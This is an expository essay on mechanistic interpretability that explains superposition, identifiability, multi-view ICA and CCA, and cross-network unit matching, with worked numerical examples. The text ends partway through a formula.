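# Identifying a neural network's features by comparing it with brains and other networks

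## Why one network's features are hard to identify, and what a second system adds

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, which are numbers that the network recomputes for every input. To compute a unit, the network multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and usually puts the sum through a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what each unit should respond to, so anyone who wants to know how the network works has to find out after training.

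Much of mechanistic interpretability is the search for *features*, which are properties of the input that a neural network represents, such as a curve in an image or the language of a sentence. When researchers study only one network, many different lists of features often fit its activity equally well. One proposed way around this is to compare the network with a second system, either a brain or a separately trained network, and look for features that appear in both.

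### Units, features and superposition

Some units in a neural network come close to representing a single feature, but others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes both kinds in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its units respond to curves of a particular orientation, and others to dog heads seen from any angle. Another unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images generated to excite that unit as strongly as possible show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no subtle theme connecting them.

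InceptionV1 offers a clue to why training might produce units that respond to unrelated things. In one of its middle layers, a single unit detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together, and the network saves a unit. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition*, meaning that the network stores more features than it has units, so each unit takes part in several.

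Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a network small enough to draw. The network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Packing features this way causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, so the interference stays low. Large networks have far more room for this, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions in a space of n dimensions grows exponentially with n, even though only n directions can be exactly perpendicular.

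The toy model treats a feature as a direction, and most later work does the same. If a layer has N units, its activity on one input is a point in a space of N dimensions. When two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, that point is at x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions. A unit stands for a single feature in the special case where the feature's direction lies along that unit's axis.

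The usual tool for recovering such directions is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network trained to reconstruct the activity of the first. As *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes it, an encoder maps a layer's activity into a larger set of numbers, a constraint keeps most of them at zero on any given input, and a decoder rebuilds the original activity from the rest. Each number in the larger set is a *latent*, a candidate feature with its own direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that latents scored as more interpretable than units on average, by an automated measure. But the researcher chooses the number of latents and the strength of the sparsity constraint, and two autoencoders trained on the same activity can find different features in it.

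Features are hard to identify partly because "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude any that a network has discovered and people have not. The third, which they lean towards while admitting that it is slightly circular, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. They suggest that "cat" seems a better feature than "cat plus car" partly because the same features keep forming in different models, so their idea of a feature already relies in part on comparing networks.

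### Why one network leaves the choice open

Suppose that a layer hands its activity x to the next layer's weights W, with nothing in between. Now multiply the activity by any invertible matrix M, and the weights by the inverse of M. The changes cancel:

(W M⁻¹)(M x) = W x

Rotating a network's internal representation and adjusting its weights to compensate can leave its output unchanged on every input, while changing what each unit responds to. Elhage and colleagues make this argument about word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. They call the basis of such a space *non-privileged*, because there is no reason to expect its axes to mean anything. A polysemantic unit is therefore no proof of superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a network may have exactly as many features as dimensions and still have polysemantic units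 throughout, because the features' directions are rotated relative to the units' axes.

The argument is much weaker where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. A common one sets every negative value to zero, and doing that before a rotation gives a different result from doing it after. Such a layer has a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to line up with units, though they often don't. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows how much the choice of axes can matter. Many of the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, are clearly edge detectors. After a random rotation, almost no edge detectors are visible, although the rotated filters carry exactly the same information.

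Different algorithms for finding a network's features pick different directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) ran several on a 256-unit layer of an image classifier, including principal component analysis, a sparse autoencoder and K-means, which sorts the activity into clusters. They scored each direction by how much the five images that excite it most resemble one another. K-means scored highest, ahead of both the sparse autoencoder and the units themselves. The score agreed fairly well with human judgements in early layers, so it helps identify directions that look coherent to people, but it doesn't show which directions the network computes with.

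Whole explanations, like features, can be hard to identify. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the field's criteria single out one explanation of a given behaviour in this sense. They trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. XOR itself can be computed in more than one way. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same output.

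Explanations were not unique at any stage. Several *circuits*, meaning subsets of the network's units and connections, reproduced the behaviour on their own, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. When the search started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one algorithm matched the network's internal states, and one algorithm could match in more than one place. These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive count on a large language model, so the size of the problem there is unknown. Méloux and colleagues also say that uniqueness may not matter for every purpose, because an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets an engineer change it may be good enough. That seems right for engineering, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a particular feature is really there.

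In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) observe that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, so they instead study whether two models share an interpretation.

### The proposal and its three claims

Some features extracted from a single network reflect the world and the task, while others reflect the random weights from which training began or the assumptions of the extraction method. There is no reason to expect a second network, trained from different random weights, to repeat the accidents of the first, so chance is a less plausible explanation for a feature found in both. Under stated assumptions, one can even prove that a second view of the same causes determines what a single view leaves ambiguous. If researchers already understand the second system, for example because they know that a certain patch of cortex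 responds to faces, they may also be able to apply its labels to matching features in the first.

A match between two systems is stronger evidence that a feature is real when the systems are more independent. Two networks trained on the same images share the quirks of those images. If the same sparse autoencoder is also run on both, an artefact of the method could appear in both as consistently as a real feature. A brain has much less in common with a network, so a match with one should be stronger evidence, but measurements of brains are noisy and coarse.

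Olah and colleagues put this idea forward in 2020 under the name *universality*, as the last of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors, and units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). Some of these low-level features also formed in models trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if the claim held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models one at a time. They also wondered about brains, and said they would count it as extremely strong evidence if a feature first found in a network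 later turned up in biology.

Six years on, the evidence points both ways. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) suggests that much of the apparent conflict comes from researchers who mean different things by universality and by "the same". *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks and brains share some representations, but argues that the systematic differences between them contradict strong versions of the claim. A blanket verdict matters less here than what a match would establish about a particular feature, and three separate claims tend to run together at that point:

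- **Recurrence:** the feature turns up in an independent system.
- **Meaning:** we know what property of the input it tracks.
- **Use:** the network's behaviour depends on it.

Curve detectors show how much the evidence for each can differ. They appear in four classifiers, which supports recurrence. To test meaning, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves at many angles and checked that each unit fired only near its own orientation, and not for straight lines or sharp corners. To test use, they traced the weights forward and found that units for circles and spirals take curve detectors as input in the expected way. A more direct test of use is *ablation*, which means silencing part of a network and measuring how its performance drops.

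Recurrence, meaning and use do not guarantee one another. Olah and colleagues give the standard warning about recurrence and meaning: a detector of fur texture in one network and a detector of dog bodies in another will correlate strongly over ordinary photographs, even though they are different features. Khosla and Williams note that most units in the inner layers of image classifiers matter to performance but have no discernible meaning. A network might also carry a feature with a clear meaning, such as the blurriness of a photograph, that recurs everywhere but that its later layers ignore.

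### Recording from brains and comparing two systems

When the second system is a brain, researchers mostly choose among three kinds of recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen over seconds across the whole brain, in small cubes of tissue called voxels that each contain a great many neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp with millisecond timing but locates their sources only roughly. Single-neuron recording uses fine electrodes to count the electrical spikes of individual cells, usually in animals, and covers only a tiny fraction of the cells present.

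Brain recordings are noisy. Kazemian (2025), in *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, lists head movement, eye movement, arousal and drifting attention among the causes, and warns that a model that explains 20% of the variance in the data may be a poor model or may be as good as the data allow. Researchers can distinguish these cases by estimating the *noise ceiling*, the best score possible given the reliability of the measurements. They show the subject each image several times, split the repeats into two halves and correlate the responses in the two halves. If the halves correlate at 0.5 and their noise is independent, the average over all the repeats has a reliability of 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Even a perfect model could then correlate with that average at only √0.67, or about 0.82, so a model that correlates at 0.41 reaches half the noise ceiling.

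Researchers usually compare two systems by showing both the same stimuli and recording each system's responses in a table, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit (or voxel, or latent). There are several ways to compare the tables, and what a high score can mean depends on which one they use.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) never pairs columns at all. For each system it works out how far apart the responses to every two stimuli are, and then it correlates the two lists of distances. A high score means that stimuli which are alike for one system are alike for the other. A close relative, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), works with similarities in place of distances. For tables X and Y whose columns average zero, *System identification of neural systems* (2023) gives the linear version as

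CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes, does not change if one rotates either system or scales it uniformly.

*Regression* predicts each column of one table from a weighted sum of all the columns of the other. Researchers fit the weights on some of the stimuli and score the predictions on held-out stimuli. When the target is a brain, the result is an *encoding model*. Khosla and Williams, for example, fitted fMRI responses on 70% of their images, used 10% to tune the fit and tested on the remaining 20%. Regression is more permissive than RSA because it can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it. The score also depends on which system is the target, since a large network may predict a small one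 well but not the reverse.

*One-to-one matching* allows no mixing. It pairs columns so that partners are as similar as possible, using each column once. This requires equal numbers on both sides, so Khosla and Williams devised a soft version in which a unit may divide a fixed share of weight among several partners. The share is fixed because a looser scheme, in which every unit gets its best partner and partners can be reused, inflates the scores of large networks. In one of their examples, two small networks have a similarity of zero to each other, yet each scores a perfect 1 against a third network that contains copies of both.

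### Two systems that differ by a rotation

A small example shows how much the methods' results can differ. System A has two units and is given four images. Its first unit, A1, outputs +1 for dogs and −1 for cars, and its second, A2, outputs +1 for outdoor scenes and −1 for indoor ones. System B is system A rotated by 45 degrees, so its units are B1 = (A1 + A2)/√2 and B2 = (A2 − A1)/√2.

| Image | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
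|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Dog indoors | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Car outdoors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Car indoors | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Someone who studied B alone would describe it quite differently from A. B1 contrasts outdoor dogs with indoor cars and ignores everything else.

In both systems, the distance between two images is 2 if they share one property and 2.83 if they share neither, so the six distances agree exactly and the RSA correlation is 1. CKA is also 1. Regression predicts every entry of A from B without error, because A1 = (B1 − B2)/√2 and A2 = (B1 + B2)/√2, and it predicts B from A equally well.

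One-to-one matching gives a different result. All four columns average zero and have length 2, so the correlation between A1 and B1 is (1.41 + 1.41)/(2 × 2), or 0.71. A2 and B2 also correlate at 0.71, and no other pairing does better. RSA and regression show that A and B share a *space*, but only the matching score tests whether they share *axes*. Even a perfect score on RSA or regression therefore doesn't help establish that "dog" is one of the features and "dog outdoors" is only a mixture.

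In two dimensions, no rotation can push the correlation of the best pairing below 0.71 (ignoring signs), but in higher dimensions it can fall much lower. Suppose two systems share exactly the same 100-dimensional space, and each has 100 uncorrelated, equally active units whose axes are randomly oriented within it. A unit's best match in the other system will then typically have a correlation of about a quarter with it, even though RSA and regression still show a perfect match between the systems.

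The axes of separately trained networks agree more than chance would allow, though they are not identical. Khosla and Williams took pairs of separately trained image classifiers and rotated one of each pair, step by step, from its own axes towards random ones, measuring the soft matching score at each step. The score fell steadily, whereas it should have stayed the same if the axes were arbitrary. This happened both for networks that differed only in their random starting weights and for networks that differed in architecture or training images.

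*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a reason why this might happen. It argues that if two *minimal* networks (roughly, those with no more capacity than a hard task requires) agree up to a linear map on both sides of a layer, their axes at that layer must also agree. The argument doesn't apply to the rotated pair above, which is only a table of responses with no layers around it. In networks that meet the conditions, a good regression fit at neighbouring layers would therefore also be evidence that the axes agree. Most networks that people want to interpret aren't guaranteed to be minimal, so their axes still need to be tested separately.

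## When two views of the same causes identify them

The strongest formal case for comparing systems comes from *independent component analysis* (ICA), a branch of statistics for recovering hidden causes from mixtures of them. In the classic example, microphones at a party record several people talking at once, and the problem is to work out what each person said. In general, sources s₁, …, s_D vary independently of one another, and an unknown function f mixes them into an observation x = f(s). If x is the activity of a layer and the sources are properties of the image, then undoing f would reveal directions or curves in the layer that each track one property.

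When f is linear, ICA can recover the sources up to order, sign and scale, as long as no more than one of them is Gaussian (distributed along a bell curve). Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that if more of the sources are Gaussian, the data leave a rotation undetermined. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance make a round cloud of points, which looks the same when rotated. Two independent uniform sources of equal variance make a square, whose sides show the directions of the axes.

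### Why one view is not enough

When f can be any smooth invertible function, the sides of the square no longer help. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are then always infinitely many solutions, and they showed how to build them. Take any two observed variables, x₁ and x₂. Replace x₂ by its rank among all the cases that have the same x₁:

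g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, rank) therefore counts as a set of independent components, and one can rebuild the data from it. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, since independence alone would allow any observed variable to be one of the causes. In a network, any unit could then be one of the causes.

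Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any independent sources, infinitely many invertible functions make every new variable depend on every old one while leaving the distribution unchanged. For two uniform sources, one such function transforms each into a Gaussian, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and transforms each back into a uniform variable. The new variables are also independent and uniform, but each mixes both sources, and no amount of data on x is enough to distinguish the two descriptions.

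Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets whose true factors they knew. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without using the true factors. They think the task could still be possible, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But the result would then depend on an assumption about that structure, which they want researchers to state. The sparsity constraint in a sparse autoencoder is one such assumption.

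### A Rosetta Stone with two unknown languages

Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, replace assumptions about the shape of f with a second view. The real Rosetta Stone carried one decree in three scripts, and scholars could already read the Greek. In the incomplete version there are only two texts, both in unknown languages. The model is

x₁ = f₁(g₁(s, n₁)),  x₂ = f₂(g₂(s, n₂))

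Both views start from the same sources. In each view, random noise corrupts every source separately, and then an unknown function mixes the corrupted sources. The sources and noise variables are all independent of one another. The mixing functions can be any smooth functions with smooth inverses, so each view has as many dimensions as there are sources.

The proof is easiest to follow when only the second view is noisy, so the first view is x₁ = f₁(s). The second view is generated from corrupted versions of the sources, where zᵢ is the corrupted version of source sᵢ.

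1. Train a classifier to distinguish matched pairs, in which x₁ and x₂ come from the same source values, from mismatched pairs. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, its output before conversion to a probability is log p(x₁, x₂) − log p(x₁)p(x₂).

2. Since the noise acts on each source separately, this quantity is a sum with one term per source, log p(zᵢ | sᵢ) − log p(zᵢ). The contributions of the mixing functions cancel.

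3. Build the classifier so that it has a similar form. It first passes x₁ through an invertible network to get y₁, …, y_D, and then adds up terms that each use only one of the y's together with x₂. Once training has succeeded, the two sums are equal.

4. Treat each true source as an unknown function of the y's, and differentiate both sums with respect to y₁ and then y₂. The classifier's sum disappears, because none of its terms contains both. For two sources, what remains is

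 α₁″a₁ + α₁′b₁ + α₂″a₂ + α₂′b₂ = 0

 where αᵢ is log p(zᵢ | sᵢ), the primes are derivatives with respect to sᵢ, aᵢ = (∂sᵢ/∂y₁)(∂sᵢ/∂y₂) and bᵢ = ∂²sᵢ/∂y₁∂y₂.

5. Hold the first view fixed and vary the second. The a's and b's stay the same, while the α terms change. If four settings of the second view give four linearly independent sets of coefficients, the equation can hold for all of them only if every a and b is zero. But aᵢ = 0 means that sᵢ depends on y₁ or on y₂ and not on both. So each y is one source, possibly stretched, and the mixing is undone.

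Step 5 needs a condition that Gresele and colleagues call *sufficiently distinct views*. For D sources, there must be 2D values of the second view at which the vectors of first and second derivatives are linearly independent. (Their printed definition differentiates with respect to the other variable, but the proof needs the derivatives given here.) Roughly, the distribution of the corrupted source has to change in a rich enough way as the source changes. Additive Gaussian noise doesn't meet this condition. Its second derivative is the constant −1/σ², so with two sources the vectors span at most three dimensions, but four are required. Noise whose spread shrinks as the source grows can meet the condition. The sources themselves can be Gaussian.

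With one clean view, the method recovers the sources up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each. When both views are noisy, it recovers each view's corrupted sources and matches them component by component. It then recovers the true sources exactly only in a limit, either as the noise in one view goes to zero or, under further conditions that include additive noise, as the number of views goes to infinity. In every version, a recovered "dog" variable has no label, and its scale may be reversed or nonlinear. The theorem therefore addresses whether "dog" is one of the causes or only a mixture, which regression and RSA could not settle in the example of the rotated pair. A researcher would still have to find out what the variable means and whether the network uses it.

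The proof depends on the noise, because if x₁ determined x₂ exactly, the log ratio would be infinite for matched pairs and the classifier would learn nothing useful about the sources.

### Canonical correlation, with numbers

A linear example shows what the noise does. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bach and Jordan, 2005) defines *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) as finding a linear transformation for each of two views such that each new variable in one view correlates with only one new variable in the other. If these *canonical correlations* are all different and none is zero, the directions that define the new variables are unique up to sign.

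Suppose two independent Gaussian sources each have variance 1. Each view adds its own independent Gaussian noise, with variance 0.25 for the first source and 1 for the second, and then mixes the noisy sources linearly. Before mixing, the noisy sources have variances 1.25 and 2, and each has covariance 1 with its counterpart in the other view. The canonical correlations are therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/2 = 0.5. Linear mixing doesn't change them, because CCA can undo any invertible linear map.

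The method finds the correct axes because of how the correlation between the views changes with direction. If the corrupted sources are scaled to variance 1, the correlation along the direction at angle θ from the first source in both views is ρ₁cos²θ + ρ₂sin²θ, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two canonical correlations.

| Noise variances | At 0° | At 45° | At 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
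| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the noise differs between the two sources, the correlation between the views is highest exactly along the first source and lowest along the second, so CCA recovers both axes. When the noise is equal, the correlation is 0.8 in every direction, so CCA can't distinguish the axes from any rotation of them. Without noise, the second view is a linear copy of the first and adds no information about the axes. Comparing two systems that agree imperfectly can therefore reveal more about the axes than comparing two that agree perfectly, provided the amount of noise differs from source to source.

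The theorem of Gresele and colleagues doesn't cover this example, because Gaussian noise violates its condition, but the sources are still identifiable because the example is linear. *Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging* (Richard, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) proves the general linear case for three or more views, and for two under stronger conditions. Gaussian sources are identifiable if no two of them have the same noise variances in every view, a condition that non-Gaussian sources don't need to meet.

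The result also depends on where the noise enters. Suppose the noise in the first row of the table had been added to the sum and the difference of the two sources (each divided by √2), with variances 0.25 and 1, instead of to the sources themselves. The correlations would again be 0.8 and 0.5, but CCA would return the sum and the difference as its axes. Rotating Gaussian sources of equal variance leaves their distribution unchanged, so the noise alone determines the axes. Bach and Jordan's model allows noise with any covariance in the observations, and its shared variables can still be rotated even though the canonical directions are unique. The axes CCA returns may therefore not be the causes, even when they are unique.

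Even when the model is right, CCA can recover the wrong axes. Richard and colleagues simulated three views of two sources, with noise that made the sources almost equally shared across the views. When they slightly perturbed the covariances, as a finite sample would, a version of CCA for several views could mix the two sources completely. The space that the sources span is much more stable than the axes within it, and they use a second step to correct the rotation. A layer with hundreds of features would probably have many with similar canonical correlations, so I expect this problem to be common there.

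The same method does work on brain recordings. Richard and colleagues treated each person as a view, extracted shared components from 80% of the people in four fMRI datasets, and used those components to predict held-out recordings from the other 20%. The version of their method that also makes use of non-Gaussian sources predicted best on all four datasets. Nobody knows the true components of a brain's response, so this tests whether the extracted components predict well, not whether they are the true ones.

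### Causes that are only partly shared

Two systems rarely respond to exactly the same properties of an input. In the linear case, *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources* (2022) allows each view to have both shared and private sources, and proves that if the sources are non-Gaussian, the data determine how many are shared.

*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) covers a more general case, in which the mixing functions are nonlinear, each view depends on only some of the causes, and the causes may influence one another. The paper compares the views to medical tests, where an X-ray shows a broken bone, an MRI scan shows the damage to nearby tissue, and a blood sample may reveal an infection. The method trains one encoder per view so that the outputs agree on matched inputs while staying as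 spread out as possible. The agreement requirement makes the encoders drop whatever appears in only one view, and the spread requirement keeps them from dropping anything the views share.

The encoders recover less than in the earlier theorem. They capture all of the shared causes and nothing else, but only as a block, up to a smooth invertible function. If both views depend on "dog" and "outdoors", the method can return any smooth, invertible mixture of the two. If the views share all their causes, the block is the whole representation, so the theorem adds nothing.

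Further views can divide the block. In one of their examples, with six causes and four views, views 1 and 2 share causes 1, 2, 3 and 5, while views 1 and 3 share causes 1, 2, 3 and 4. The overlap of those blocks, causes 1, 2 and 3, is then identifiable too. All four views share causes 1 and 2, so subtracting them isolates cause 3 if it is independent of them. No combination of these blocks separates causes 1 and 2, because they occur together in every view. For interpretability, this suggests that several systems that miss different causes would be more useful than many copies of one system.

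In simulations with independent causes, the learned block predicted the shared causes almost perfectly and the private ones hardly at all. On two sets of images, the method separated individual factors better than an older method but far from perfectly, scoring 0.42 and 0.30 out of 1, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 for the older method.

### How well a network and a brain fit the assumptions

Gresele and colleagues suggest applying their theorem to several people's brain responses to the same stimulus. Applying it to a network and a brain is an analogy to that use, and some of the theorem's assumptions fit better than others.

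If both systems receive the same images, they share the properties of those images as causes. They needn't share all of them, since a network may respond to fine texture that a person ignores, but Yao and colleagues' results allow for that. The assumption that the causes are independent is harder to defend, because dogs and grass tend to appear together in photographs. Yao and colleagues drop that assumption too, but they then recover blocks of causes rather than individual ones.

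A trained image classifier usually gives the same activity each time it receives the same image, so it can serve as the clean view, with the brain as the noisy one. But the theorem also requires the brain's noise to corrupt each cause separately, before the causes are mixed. Head movement disturbs many voxels at once, and drowsiness probably weakens the response to many properties together. Noise like this resembles the case in which CCA returned the sum and the difference. Gresele and colleagues propose treating the noise as variability specific to each view, which is more realistic, but that variability would still have to act on each cause separately.

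Invertibility is the assumption least likely to hold. Different patterns of firing within a voxel can produce the same reading, and a classifier's later layers discard details that don't affect the label. Superposition adds another problem, because it means a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and the theorem requires as many dimensions as sources. Sparse autoencoders handle this by assuming that few features are active at once, but Gresele and colleagues' proof doesn't use that assumption.

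Comparing two networks raises a different difficulty because both are deterministic. If each layer preserved all the causes, one layer's activity would determine the other's, and the proof, which requires noise, would fail. Separate training gives each network its own quirks, which might serve as noise if they varied from image to image independently of the causes and of the other network's quirks. That independence is doubtful when the networks were trained on the same images.

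## Matching single units between separately trained networks

The simplest way to find out how alike separately trained networks are is to train one design several times and compare the results. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made the first systematic attempt in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of a network closely based on AlexNet to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The copies started from different random weights and ended within 0.2 percentage points of one another in accuracy.

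### Four copies of one image classifier

Li and colleagues ran the same images through two of the copies and, layer by layer, correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other. The first layer has 96 units, so its correlations fill a 96 × 96 table. Correlation ignores overall response strength, which is useful because similar units can differ a lot in strength. In one copy, for example, a second-layer unit for horizontal lines was on average more than four times as active as similar units in two other copies.

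Li and colleagues matched units one-to-one and also greedily, pairing each unit with the one in the other copy that correlated best with it, even if that unit already had a partner. The two methods gave most units the same partner, especially the well-matched ones. Where the methods differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. They suggest that one copy might use six units to represent faces while the other uses five, so that one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

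The table gives the share of units whose correlation with their best partner was above 0.5. It also gives the error when Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other copy's units, first with no restriction on the weights and then with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.

| Layer | Units | Partner above 0.5 | Error, no penalty | Error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
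| 1 | 96 | 83% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 256 | 63% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 384 | 37% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 384 | 8% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| 5 | 256 | 25% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

In the first two layers the penalty hardly raised the error, so a few units in one copy predict a unit in the other almost as well as the whole layer does. The second-layer predictions used 2.5 units on average. In the first layer, a somewhat stronger penalty than the one in the table lowered the average to 4.7 units but raised the error to 0.235. Li and colleagues don't count the units that matched only as part of a group, and these averages include units that already had a good single partner. In one of their examples of a group match, four second-layer units in one copy and three in the other all respond to green objects.

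The deeper layers are harder to interpret. Predictions there were poor, with errors close to the roughly 0.5 that Li and colleagues found in every layer under the strongest penalty they tried. The features in these layers may be unique to each copy, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fitting may also have gone wrong. In layer 5, for example, the error was lower with the penalty than without it.

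They concluded that the copies learn the same small subspaces but not the same axes within them. Later work has revised the conclusion about the axes.

### Networks with different designs and tasks

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extends the search to image networks that differ in design and in what they learned to do. Five of them analyse images and the rest generate them. Of the five, one learned to classify photographs, one learned to match them with captions, one learned to fill in missing patches, and two learned without labels by a method called DINO.

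The researchers used a generator to produce 1,600 images and showed them to the networks that analyse images. Each unit produces a map of where in the image it is active. The researchers scaled these maps to the same size and correlated them across images and positions. They kept a pair of units if each was among the other's five best matches. If a generator unit had such a match in every other network, they called the whole set *Rosetta neurons*. After they merged near-duplicates, about 50 concepts typically remained. For the ImageNet class "tench", a freshwater fish, these included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone.

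The rule for keeping pairs sets no minimum correlation, so the most highly correlated pair between any two networks always passes. Requiring a partner in every network is stricter. Finding 50 concepts this way shows that some units recur across very different networks, but not what share of all units do.

Including a generator also helps identify what a matched pair of units represents. The researchers could search for images that activate a single pair, and in one case this showed that the shared concept was the colour red rather than the hat that the example photographs might suggest.

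*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of Rosetta neurons in language models at five sizes, from about 400 million to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each example spans three separately built model families. So matched units still exist in much larger networks, but selected examples can't show whether the share of units that match rises or falls with size.

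### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) estimated the share of units that match between networks and included a baseline for chance. They trained five copies of a medium-sized GPT-2 language model from different random starts and compared their responses to 100 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words). They studied the feed-forward layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately.

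For each unit in one copy, they found its highest correlation with any unit in each of the other four. They then replaced the units in the other copies with random mixtures of units from the same layer, and found the highest correlation again. The *excess correlation* is the difference, averaged over the four copies:

excess = mean of (best correlation with a unit − best correlation with a random mixture)

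Gurnee and colleagues called a unit *universal* if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units passed, or about 1.3%. The share was almost the same in the language model Pythia-160M, but it was 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal units. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small than to GPT-2 medium.

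This result is much lower than the 83% in the first layer of Li and colleagues' classifier, but the criteria differ. Li and colleagues counted any correlation above 0.5, whereas under Gurnee and colleagues' rule, a unit needs 0.8 to pass if random mixtures reach 0.3. However, Gurnee and colleagues kept the design and training data the same to make matches as likely as possible, so they expected less agreement between models that differ more. A feature may also be present in the other network even if its unit has no match there. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) argue in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that networks get low matching scores when they pack the same features into their units in different combinations.

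Universal units seem easier to interpret. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally respond very strongly, as a unit for one specific thing should. The activity of the other units looks more like a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of the universal units into families. Some respond to a particular word or letter (18 of the 26 letters have one). Others respond to a token's position in the text, to plurals, or to places in Japan. But the researchers inspected universal units by hand before writing the automated tests that sorted them, so the tests suited those units from the start. They compared universal units with the rest using statistics of activity and weights, which is weaker evidence than ratings by people who didn't know which units were universal.

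There are also fewer universal features than universal units. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate units within a single network, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) examines five more GPT-2 models over the course of training. Universal units appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly worsened the models' predictions, and universal units in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. The ablation results support the claim that the network uses these units as a group, but they don't establish what any one unit contributes.

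### Why single units match at all

If a layer's axes were arbitrary, rotating them would not affect how well the units of two networks match, but in Khosla and Williams's rotation test it did. They measured the match with their soft matching score, which is

score = max over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

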